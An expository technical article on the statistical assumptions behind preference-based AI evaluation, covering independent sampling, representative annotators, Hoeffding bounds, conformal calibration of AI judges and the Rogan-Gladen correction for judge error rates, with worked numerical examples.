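# Data assumptions in preference-based evaluation of AI: independent samples and representative annotators

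## What preference-based evaluation measures and what it assumes

Preference-based evaluation scores an AI system by whether people prefer its answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers to it, then records which answer is better. Thousands of these records yield a win rate, a place on a leaderboard or an accuracy figure. Developers rely on the method for advice, conversation and other tasks that have no answer key. The same records serve as training data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shapes a language model's behaviour.

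The scores depend on the assumptions that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution and that the annotators represent the population the result describes. Either assumption can hold when the other fails, but the two are easy to confuse because people use the word "random" loosely for both.

### How people and AI judges supply labels

A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better, or that they judged the two tied or both bad. An annotator is anyone who supplies such labels, paid or unpaid. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual ways of collecting these labels. In an early Anthropic interface, an annotator talked with a model and chose between two candidate replies. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, shows visitors two answers and lets them vote for one or declare a tie. Some projects use graded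 scales, such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers often discard the grades afterwards and keep only which answer was preferred. All of these labels are relative, so an answer can be preferred even when both are wrong.

Most labels for the leading models come from professional workers, hired through vendors and given detailed instructions. Lambert considers it an open question whether these workers follow the instructions or their own values, and how many people it takes to represent a population. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If the rest reflect real differences between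 people, changing the annotators can change a system's score even when the system stays the same. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, which starts by defining a target population.

An AI judge is a language model that gives preference labels or scores in place of a person. Its main attraction is price. Lambert estimates that a human label cost at least $1 in 2026, and sometimes more than $10, while an AI label cost less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove bias, such as a judge's preference for its own style of writing.

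For this reason, evaluators check AI judges against people. A calibration set is a set of human-labelled examples used to set a threshold for the judge or estimate its errors. The test set is the set of examples used to compute the reported result. For example, an evaluator might find the confidence level above which the judge agreed with people on 90% of the calibration examples, and then accept only verdicts above that level on the test set. This applies an error rate estimated on one set to another, so the two sets need to be similar, but they often differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers build calibration sets to study how a judge errs, but build test sets to reflect realistic use.

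### The quantity behind the score

An estimand is the exact quantity in the target population that a score estimates. The target population, in turn, consists of the people, prompts, systems and period that the result describes. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines the estimand for preference data as follows. Let P be a reference distribution over triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is a prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Let S(x, y) be the number that the evaluated scorer assigns to answer y under prompt x. The scorer can be an AI judge, a reward model (a model that learns from preference labels to score answers) or a language model that scores a text by how probable it finds it. The estimand is then

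A(P) = Pr[ S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻) ], for a triple drawn at random from P.

A is the probability that the scorer ranks the preferred answer higher. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference, and 0.5 means the scorer does no better than guessing. A win rate between two systems similarly estimates the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one system's answer to the other's on a randomly drawn prompt.

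Because the inequality is strict, a tied score counts as disagreement. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses nearly the same measure but gives a tie half a point. How ties are counted hardly matters for the models in one of Li's experiments, which tied on at most 1% of pairs, but it could matter a great deal for a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5.

A benchmark contains a finite list of triples, and its score is the fraction on which the scorer agrees with the label. That fraction estimates A(P), and another list from the same distribution would give a somewhat different fraction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly describes a benchmark's questions as coming from an unseen "super-population" of questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, also treats an evaluation result as a noisy estimate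 of a population quantity.

A scorer's A depends partly on P, because P is part of the definition. Li tested eight Qwen2.5 language models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Overall agreement ranged from 0.615 for the smallest model to 0.771 for the largest instruction-tuned one. Agreement was high on code and lower on refusals, safety and adversarial pairs. A hypothetical model with 0.9 agreement on code and 0.6 on safety would score 0.75 on an even mixture of the two, but the same model would score 0.84 if code made up four fifths of the pairs.

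### How many pairs an estimate needs

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between an average and its expected value when the data points are independent and lie within a fixed range. Agreement on a pair is either 0 or 1, so the inequality applies directly. Write Â for the observed fraction over K independent pairs. Then

Pr( |Â − A| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when K ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), so halving the error ε requires four times as many pairs. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05, and the formula gives 3.69 / 0.005, or about 738 pairs. Li also calculates 185 pairs for an error of 0.10 and 4,612 for an error of 0.02.

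The bound also gives an interval for A from an observed score. If a scorer agrees with the label on 720 of 1,000 independent pairs, the observed fraction is 0.72, the radius is about 0.043, and the interval is 0.677 to 0.763. The interval is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the distribution. On the full 5,120 RewardBench pairs, the Hoeffding radius was 0.019, while the bootstrap, which re-estimates the score on many resamples of the same data, gave half-widths between 0.012 and 0.013.

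The formula depends only on K, ε and δ. It has no term for who labelled the pairs or where the prompts came from, so 738 independent pairs suffice for any distribution, including the wrong one. Li states explicitly that the bound does not account for label noise. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, the measured agreement of a scorer whose true agreement is 0.80 will tend towards 0.74, however many pairs the evaluator collects. Li also lists mismatch between the evaluation set and the target distribution, and contamination, since a model that saw the test pairs in training may score well on those pairs alone. The bound also does not allow for developers who try many versions on one benchmark and report the best, or for a scoring rule that does not suit the question.

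### Independence, identical distribution and exchangeability

"Independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) data meet two conditions. Independence means that no example carries information about another. Identical distribution means that every example comes from the same distribution, with no trend from the first to the last. Under distribution shift, this second condition fails between datasets because the calibration data come from a different distribution than the test or deployment data.

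A benchmark score can be much less precise when its questions are related than when the same number of questions are independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions on it. Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 for an Anthropic model assuming the questions were independent, and 1.34 after accounting for the shared passages. Roughly a thousand independent questions would give the larger standard error.

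Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines variables as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. I.i.d. draws are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though each draw changes what is left. In the book's example, two variables take the values 0 and 1. The outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but they are dependent because if the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4.

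Conformal prediction, a family of methods for setting thresholds and prediction intervals from a calibration set, assumes only that examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Under this assumption, if a new example and 99 calibration examples are sorted by some score, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five highest.

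Exchangeability alone is not enough for Hoeffding's inequality. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that averaging several i.i.d. distributions usually gives variables that are exchangeable but dependent. Suppose a project picks one annotator at random and has that person label all 1,000 pairs. The labels can be exchangeable, because their order doesn't matter. But their average converges to that person's rate of agreement, and more labels from the same person would not bring it closer to the population's rate.

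### Prompts, answers, annotators and dates

K is the number of pairs, but each row of preference data also samples a prompt, a version of the system that produced the answers, an annotator and a date. A thousand rows may contain a thousand prompts but only five annotators, all working in the same week. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, treats such conditions separately and is used to estimate how well a score generalizes to other, equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to ratings by language models, where the wording of the rating instructions, the choice of rating model and the repeated runs each contribute error.

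Any of these can cause problems. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which builds prediction intervals for leaderboard ratings, warns that calibration prompts may be easier than those in deployment, and that the same prompt can be used to compare many pairs of models. Calibration can also fail when the prompts stay the same but the answers change. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) highlights the case where a new version of a system writes in a different style or at greater length, which changes the judge's bias and makes the old calibration stop working.

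*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studied human reviewers who scored an AI agent in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance between cases, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. With effects of that size, a change in who reviews can look like a change in the agent, and an analyst can tell the two apart only if there is some overlap between reviewers.

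### Two premises that can fail separately

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) found no single mathematical definition of a representative sample. It starts from six usages of "representative" that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller catalogued in 1979. In one, the sample is a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion. In others, the sample covers every group in whatever proportion, no selective force shaped it, or the word is mere praise. The useful sense for evaluation is close to the miniature, but the sample only has to match the population on whatever affects the quantity measured. A claim that a sample is representative therefore needs to specify both the population and the quantity. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) observes that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on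 another. For example, a panel that matches a country's population by age and sex may still consist entirely of people who label text for a living.

Votes can be i.i.d. even when the annotators don't represent the people whose preferences matter. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patients prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. It draws 1,000 names at random from a very large register of software developers, gives each person one randomly chosen prompt, and records one vote from each. These votes are effectively i.i.d. If 720 of them favour A, the confidence interval from 0.677 to 0.763 is valid for developers. But patients might be evenly split, and polling another 10,000 developers would only narrow the interval around the share of developers who prefer A.

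Now suppose the hospital recruits ten patients who match its patient population in age, language and diagnosis, and each of them labels 100 pairs. The panel is as representative as ten people can be, and the file again has 1,000 rows. But three of the patients dislike long answers and chatbot A is wordy, so A loses most of their 300 comparisons for the same reason. In the extreme case, where each patient always votes the same way, the file holds only ten independent observations. The Hoeffding radius is then 0.43 instead of 0.043, which is too wide to be of much use.

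Real data shows a milder form of the same problem. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of toxicity ratings in which the same annotators rated batches of 20 social media comments. They simulated comparisons between a model that answers like the annotators and a slightly corrupted copy of it, to find how many ratings a significance test needs to tell the two apart. When they ignored that annotators recur across comments, 500 ratings were enough on most measures. When they kept each batch with its own annotators, the test needed 2,500 ratings on five of the eight measures, including plain accuracy.

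### What a random split can and cannot do

The usual way to get a calibration set and a test set is to shuffle one pool of data and split it in two. Every row has the same chance of landing in a given half, so the halves have similar prompts, answers, annotators and dates, apart from chance differences. The shuffle makes the rows exchangeable because it amounts to drawing without replacement, though rows that share a prompt or an annotator bring complications. This concerns only how the two halves relate to each other. If the hospital splits its developers' votes at random, a threshold that it sets on one half will work on the other, even though none of the votes came from patients.

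In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the labels of a weaker "teacher" model. They measured accuracy both on the held-out part of the same preference dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness, which had their own prompts, answer styles and annotation rules. One model, trained on the dataset HelpSteer3, beat its teacher by 0.33 percentage points on HelpSteer3's own test set but fell 2.61 points short of it on Anthropic's helpfulness data, even though the researchers had trained the model with a method they designed to improve transfer.

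The pattern is an old one in language processing. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared scores from several kinds of split with performance on newly collected samples, and found that random splits consistently overestimated that performance. One response is to make the test data deliberately unlike the training data. *Splytters* (2026), a software library that does this, includes a toy problem on which the same classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. The lower scores don't estimate performance in deployment either, because real users' data isn't chosen to be as different as possible from the training data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation, concludes that no single split is right and that the choice depends on the purpose. For instance, if a result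 is meant to describe next month's users, a split by date is more suitable than a random one.

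## A guarantee of agreement with humans that needs an i.i.d. calibration set

An AI judge that agrees with people on 78% of all items may agree with them far more often on items where its confidence is high. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this idea in a method called selective evaluation. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. A statistical test on a calibration set determines the threshold and guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people on the items judged. The guarantee holds only if the calibration items are i.i.d. draws from the distribution that the judge will face later.

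### The threshold and the confidence score

Let x be a prompt with two answers, f(x) the judge's verdict, y the human label, and c(x) the judge's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. For a threshold λ, the risk is the probability that the judge disagrees with the human label on an item it judges:

R(λ) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y | c(x) ≥ λ ].

The evaluator chooses a tolerated risk α and an error level δ, and the method returns a threshold λ̂ such that R(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ. If α is 0.15, people may disagree with up to 15% of the verdicts. If δ is 0.1, up to one calibration set in ten may produce a threshold that is too low.

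If the confidence score is poor, the method judges few items. The probability that the judge model assigns to its own verdict tends to be too high, so Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with five example preferences representing a different annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, this "Simulated Annotators" score reduced the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095.

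### From a count of disagreements to a bound

Suppose n calibration items reach the threshold and the judge disagrees with the human label on k of them. The empirical disagreement risk is k/n. It may be lower than the true risk by luck, so the method uses an upper bound:

R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which Pr[ Bin(n, R) ≤ k ] ≥ δ.

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n independent trials, each with probability R of disagreement. The bound is the highest true risk R at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at least δ.

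If 300 items above the threshold include 30 disagreements and δ = 0.1, the empirical risk is 0.10 and the exact binomial upper bound is about 0.126. The threshold passes if the evaluator tolerates a risk of 15% but fails at 12%. With 50 disagreements among 500 items, the bound falls to about 0.119, which passes at 12%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 0.162 for the original 300 items, so the threshold would fail even at 15%.

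The guarantee needs i.i.d. sampling because the binomial count treats the items as independent trials with the same probability of disagreement. Suppose the 300 items come from only 60 prompts, with five comparisons each, and for each prompt the judge is either right on all five or wrong on all five. The data are then equivalent to 60 trials with 6 disagreements. The correct bound is about 0.169, which exceeds 15%, so the threshold fails at that level.

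An evaluator who tried hundreds of thresholds and kept the most favourable would too often choose one that passed by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing. They start from a strict threshold, such as 0.999, work downwards in a fixed order, and stop when the upper bound exceeds α. The last threshold to pass becomes λ̂. The procedure can end on a threshold with excessive risk only if the strictest such threshold passes, which has probability at most δ. It therefore doesn't need to divide δ among the thresholds, as a Bonferroni correction would.

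In practice, the sequence has to start at a threshold that enough items reach. Even with no disagreements, passing at a 15% risk takes 15 items.

### Escalating from cheap to strong judges

The full method sends each item to a cheap judge first, and to a stronger one only if the cheap judge abstains. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. They set each judge's threshold separately, using only the calibration items on which earlier judges abstained. If GPT-4-turbo also abstains, the item stays unjudged.

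With three judges, each calibration uses an error level of δ/3. The cascade's risk is a weighted average of the three judges' risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The probability that at least one judge's risk exceeds α is at most δ/3 + δ/3 + δ/3 = δ.

The savings depend on the confidence score. With one simulated annotator, the cascade cost about 66% as much as a single GPT-4-turbo call per item, and it judged 60.9% of the Arena items. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as the single call and judged 63.2%.

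### Results on random splits

The researchers set δ to 0.1 and ran the method on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. They used 500 calibration items each for TL;DR (summaries of online posts) and the Arena data, and 392 for Auto-J, a smaller benchmark for AI judges. A run succeeded if agreement on its test items reached the target. The table compares the cascade with a simpler method that uses GPT-4-turbo alone and chooses the lowest threshold whose empirical risk is under α, without computing an upper bound on the true risk.

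| Dataset | Target agreement | Simple method: share judged | Simple method: successful runs | Cascade: share judged | Cascade: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.9% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The simple method fails about half the time because it leaves no margin for chance. The cascade succeeds in slightly over 90% of runs, which meets the level set by δ. The guarantee holds regardless of the judges' quality, but the share of cases judged depends on that quality. All three judge models are now old, so the shares may be different with current models.

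These success rates confirm the arithmetic, but they don't test the i.i.d. assumption, because a random split gives both sets the same distribution. Even if the rows were related because ten people had labelled the entire Arena pool, a random draw would estimate the pool's disagreement rate equally well. About 90% of runs would still succeed, but the threshold could fail for an eleventh person.

### Whose agreement the guarantee covers

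The human label means different things in different datasets. TL;DR has several labels per pair, and Jung and colleagues take the majority vote. The Arena data has one vote per item, so the guarantee there is of agreement with a single visitor, who may hold a minority view. A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. For one pair of summaries in the paper, the judge's verdict counts as correct although only 60% of the annotators shared it.

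Jung and colleagues also checked whether the judges abstain on items that divide people. They collected three to five new labels for each of 600 Arena items from 21 annotators, all fluent in English and with a bachelor's degree. On average, 90.2% of an item's annotators agreed with the majority when the cascade had given a verdict, compared with 81.5% when it had abstained. Abstaining on contested items is sensible, but it changes the target population, so a win rate computed only from the judged items describes the less contested part of the data.

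### Calibrating on some systems and testing on others

Evaluators often have labelled answers from known systems and want to judge new ones. To simulate this, Jung and colleagues split the Arena data into two parts with no evaluated system in common, then calibrated on one and tested on the other. Across 1,000 such splits, the method met its target in more than 90% of runs at every target level from 70% to 90% agreement. At the 85% target, it judged 55.4% of cases, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test.

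This test changed the systems but did not deliberately vary the annotators, the source of the prompts or the dates. It also divided the systems at random, whereas in practice new systems are usually better than the ones in the calibration set, which may make their answers harder to tell apart. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes checking, separately for each new system, whether the calibrated judge scores match human labels on average. If they don't, the evaluator should recalibrate or refrain from reporting absolute scores.

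### How much a shift can add to the risk

A general limit covers any change between calibration and deployment, including a change of annotators. Fix a threshold, and let P be the distribution of judged items and their human labels in the calibration data. Let Q be the corresponding distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event:

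TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

"The judge disagrees with the human label" is one such event, and its probability is the risk. Therefore

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + TV(P, Q).

This holds at every threshold, including the one that calibration selects, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk in deployment is at most α + TV(P, Q). For example, suppose the risk is 10% in calibration, and 5% of the judged items in deployment are of a new kind that the judge always gets wrong. Then TV(P, Q) is 0.05, and the risk rises to 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, just below the bound of 10% + 5% = 15%.

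The relevant distance is between the items the judge answers in each dataset, and it can exceed the distance between the full datasets. If the full datasets are 0.05 apart and the judge answers 63% of each, the answered items can be up to 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08, apart.

Evaluators can rarely calculate this distance, because it depends on human labels they don't yet have for the deployment data. If they compare only the prompts and answers, they can miss the shift completely. For example, the hospital from the earlier example might calibrate a judge on developers' votes and use it to predict patients' preferences. Even if the prompts and answers are identical, the risk can rise by up to the share of judged items on which patients and developers prefer different answers.

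### When confidence does not track agreement

Fixed-sequence testing works best if disagreement becomes rarer as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this pattern does not always hold. With Llama3-8B as the judge on Arena data, agreement with people did not rise steadily with the Simulated Annotators confidence score. They instead train a small neural network to rank items where the judge agreed with people above items where it did not. They train it to separate the two groups by a margin, and adjust the size of the margin to the data.

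The researchers repeated the test over 1,000 random splits with an 85% target and a newer cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. With Simulated Annotators, the cascade met the target in 90.2% of runs on Arena data, 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The learned score raised these rates to 92.7%, 79.2% and 51.6%.

Poor ordering probably doesn't fully explain the failures. In fixed-sequence testing, poor ordering should stop the sequence early, so that fewer items are judged, but the guarantee remains valid. Yet when the cascade used the judge models' own probabilities as confidence, it judged 58.6% of the HH-RLHF items and met the target in none of the 1,000 runs. Some other part of the set-up must have violated the theorem's conditions.

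The learned score has its own i.i.d. assumption. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on its ranking errors assuming the training pairs are independent, but they built 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples per dataset, so some examples must appear in several pairs.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Some later methods require only exchangeability but give a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) scores each correct calibration verdict as α and each wrong one as −(1 − α). It then chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the scores of the accepted verdicts total at least 1, a margin that allows for the unseen test item. At a 10% risk target (α = 0.1), one wrong verdict cancels nine correct ones.

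With 300 judged calibration items and a 10% target, this rule allows 29 wrong verdicts, whereas the binomial bound with δ = 0.1 allows 22. The binomial bound keeps the error rate below 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets. SCOPE's guarantee applies to the error rate averaged over calibration sets, so individual sets can exceed the target. In 1,000 random splits of 2,000 Arena items, four judge models had average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% and judged between 43.0% and 58.3% of the items. Because these averages are so close to 10%, many individual splits may have exceeded it. Badshah and colleagues warn that changes in benchmarks or prompts may weaken the guarantee.

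The meaning of "risk" also varies between methods. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) does not count abstentions as errors, so its guarantee limits the share of all items that receive a wrong verdict. If that share is 5% and the judge gives a verdict on 40% of the items, 12.5% of its verdicts are wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends guarantees of agreement with people from pairs to larger sets of candidate answers.

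### Intervals for judge scores

Many AI judges give scores, for example from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two answers. Split conformal prediction turns such a score into an interval for the human score. For each of n calibration examples, the evaluator computes the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score, then sorts these errors. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest error. For a new example, the interval runs from q below the judge's score to q above it.

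With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.10, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8, a judge score of 3.5 gives an interval from 2.7 to 4.3. The human score falls outside this interval only if the new error is among the ten largest of all 100, which has a 10% chance of happening if the errors are exchangeable.

This rank argument holds only if the new error is no more likely than the others to rank near the top. That condition fails if the new texts are harder to score, or if the new annotators are stricter than the old ones. The intervals' 90% coverage is also an average over examples, so coverage could be 97% on easy texts and much lower on hard ones.

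Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods with three judge models on 30 random half-and-half splits of the data. On SummEval (1,600 summaries), the seven methods that produce continuous intervals mostly came close to the 90% coverage target, but their intervals were not always narrow enough to be useful. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one of the better methods gave intervals averaging 0.69 points wide for consistency but 2.62 for coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

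On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, coverage often fell short, in one case to 68.9%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the calibration sets were too small, but the rank argument holds at any sample size. These methods first fit a model to predict the scores or errors, and another possible cause is that they fit it on the same examples they then rank. That would make the calibration errors too small, and a new error wouldn't be exchangeable with them.

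In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) met the 90% target for all 16 combinations of four judges and four criteria, again on random splits of SummEval data. But for fluency and consistency, the sets of plausible scores contained on average between 4.5 and 5 of the five possible scores, so they excluded almost nothing. Gupta and Kumar interpret a wide set as a sign that a text is hard to judge. But their method uses the same margin q for every text in a split, and the width varies only because the ends of the scale cut some sets short.

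Combining judges does not remove the i.i.d. assumption. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) averages the intervals of three judges and recalibrates the result. Its proof of at least 90% coverage assumes i.i.d. data, which makes the errors exchangeable. In the reported results, however, one variant covered only 71% to 79% on the four reasoning datasets, close to the average coverage of the three separate judges, although recalibration should have raised it to about 90%.

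These coverage figures all come from random splits, so they do not show how well the intervals work when the test and calibration data come from different distributions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *CS-WCP* (2026) adapt conformal methods to such shifts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects the bias in a judge's average score.

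## Correcting an AI judge's scores when calibration and test data differ

Selective evaluation discards the verdicts a judge is unsure of, but evaluators often need an average over the whole test set, such as the share of a system's answers that people would accept or the share of comparisons it would win. The judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of this average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), removes the bias with a formula from epidemiology. The formula still works when good answers are more common in the test set than in the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those rates can change if different people supply the labels.

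### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose people label each answer good or bad, and the judge passes or fails it. For a win rate, "good" means that a person preferred the evaluated system's answer, and "pass" means that the judge did. The estimand θ is the share of test answers that people would label good. Two probabilities describe the judge:

- Sensitivity, q₁ = Pr[ judge passes | people label the answer good ]
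- Specificity, q₀ = Pr[ judge fails | people label the answer bad ]

The judge passes good answers with probability q₁ and bad ones with probability 1 − q₀. Its overall pass rate p is therefore

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In AI evaluation, p comes from the test set, and q₀ and q₁ come from a calibration set that has both human labels and the judge's verdicts. The judge must do better than chance, which means q₀ + q₁ must be greater than 1.

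A judge with specificity 0.7 and sensitivity 0.9 has a pass rate of 0.6θ + 0.3 when the true share is θ. This is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when θ is above it. The pass rate also shrinks differences between systems, so two systems whose true shares are 10 points apart differ by only 6 points in pass rate.

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 values of θ, with 1,000 test answers, 200 calibration answers and 10,000 repetitions. At all but a few values, the usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained θ. Their interval around the corrected estimate contained θ about 95% of the time at every value.

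### The cost of the correction

The corrected interval is much wider because it includes the uncertainty about the judge. With n test answers, and m₀ bad and m₁ good answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

If θ is 0.5 and the calibration set has 100 answers of each kind, 1,000 test answers give a corrected interval of about 0.40 to 0.60. The raw interval would be 0.57 to 0.63, which is narrower but excludes the true value. Unlimited test answers would only narrow the corrected interval to 0.41 to 0.59, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

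An evaluator could instead spend those 200 labels on a random sample of test answers and ignore the judge. That would give an interval of 0.43 to 0.57, so in this example the judge makes the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the judge to help, even at θ = 0.5, where it is most likely to help. None of the seven judges they tried on Arena data met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. Better models may still fall short on Arena data, because each label there is one visitor's vote. If two visitors often disagree about the same pair, no judge can match single votes 85% of the time.

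For the main Arena test, Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They split the labelled pairs at random 100 times, using 90% for testing and 10% for calibration. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate closely matched models. Like other tests based on random splits, this one also doesn't show how well the correction works when the calibration data come from a different source.

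To handle ties and graded scales, the method replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers of each true grade. The table has six independent rates for three outcomes and 30 for six grades. In a simulation with six grades, a judge that favoured the middle of the scale put 312 of 1,000 items in a grade where only 250 belonged. The corrected estimate was 265, but its standard error was about five times that of the uncorrected count.

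### What each estimator needs to stay the same

The share of good answers often differs between calibration and test sets, for example when developers calibrate a judge on an old system and then test a better one. Evaluators can also create the difference deliberately, because the right mix of good and bad answers in the calibration set narrows the interval. For the judge above and a pass rate of 0.8, the allocation rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would assign 140 of 200 labels to good answers and 60 to bad ones.

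The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes the judge's average score on the test set and adds the average of human label minus judge score on the calibration set. If the judge scores 5 points too high on average in calibration, the method subtracts 5 points from the test result. It also works for numerical scores, and its variance is low when the judge's errors are small. But it requires the judge's average error to be the same in both sets.

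Suppose the true share of good answers is 0.5 in the test set and 0.25 in the calibration set, while specificity stays at 0.7 and sensitivity at 0.9. The judge passes 60% of the test answers and 45% of the calibration answers. Its pass rate in the calibration set is 0.20 above the true share, so prediction-powered inference gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for the test set. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.50, which is the true share. The table shows the results for this example from the five estimators that Lee and colleagues compare.

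| Estimator | Calculation | What must hold | Estimate (truth: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Share of test answers that the judge passes | The pass rate equals the true share in the test set | 0.60 |
| Calibration labels only | Share of calibration answers that people label good | The share of good answers is the same in both sets | 0.25 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Test pass rate plus the average of human label minus verdict in calibration | The judge's average error is the same | 0.40 |
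| Conditional calibration | Share good among passed and failed calibration answers, weighted by the test pass rate | A pass, or a fail, is equally likely to mean a good answer | 0.32 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Formula above | Sensitivity and specificity are the same | 0.50 |

Conditional calibration fails because the probability that a passed answer is good depends on how common good answers are. In this calibration set, half of the passed answers are good, compared with three quarters in the test set. Similarly, a positive screening result is less reliable when the disease is rare.

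PPI++, a later version of prediction-powered inference, starts from the share of good answers in the calibration data and adds λ times the judge's pass rate on the test data minus its pass rate on the calibration data. In the example, the estimate is 0.25 + λ × 0.15. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 0.40. PPI++ normally picks the λ that minimizes variance, which here is about 0.45 if the test set is large, and the estimate falls to 0.32. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that setting λ to 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) removes the bias and makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

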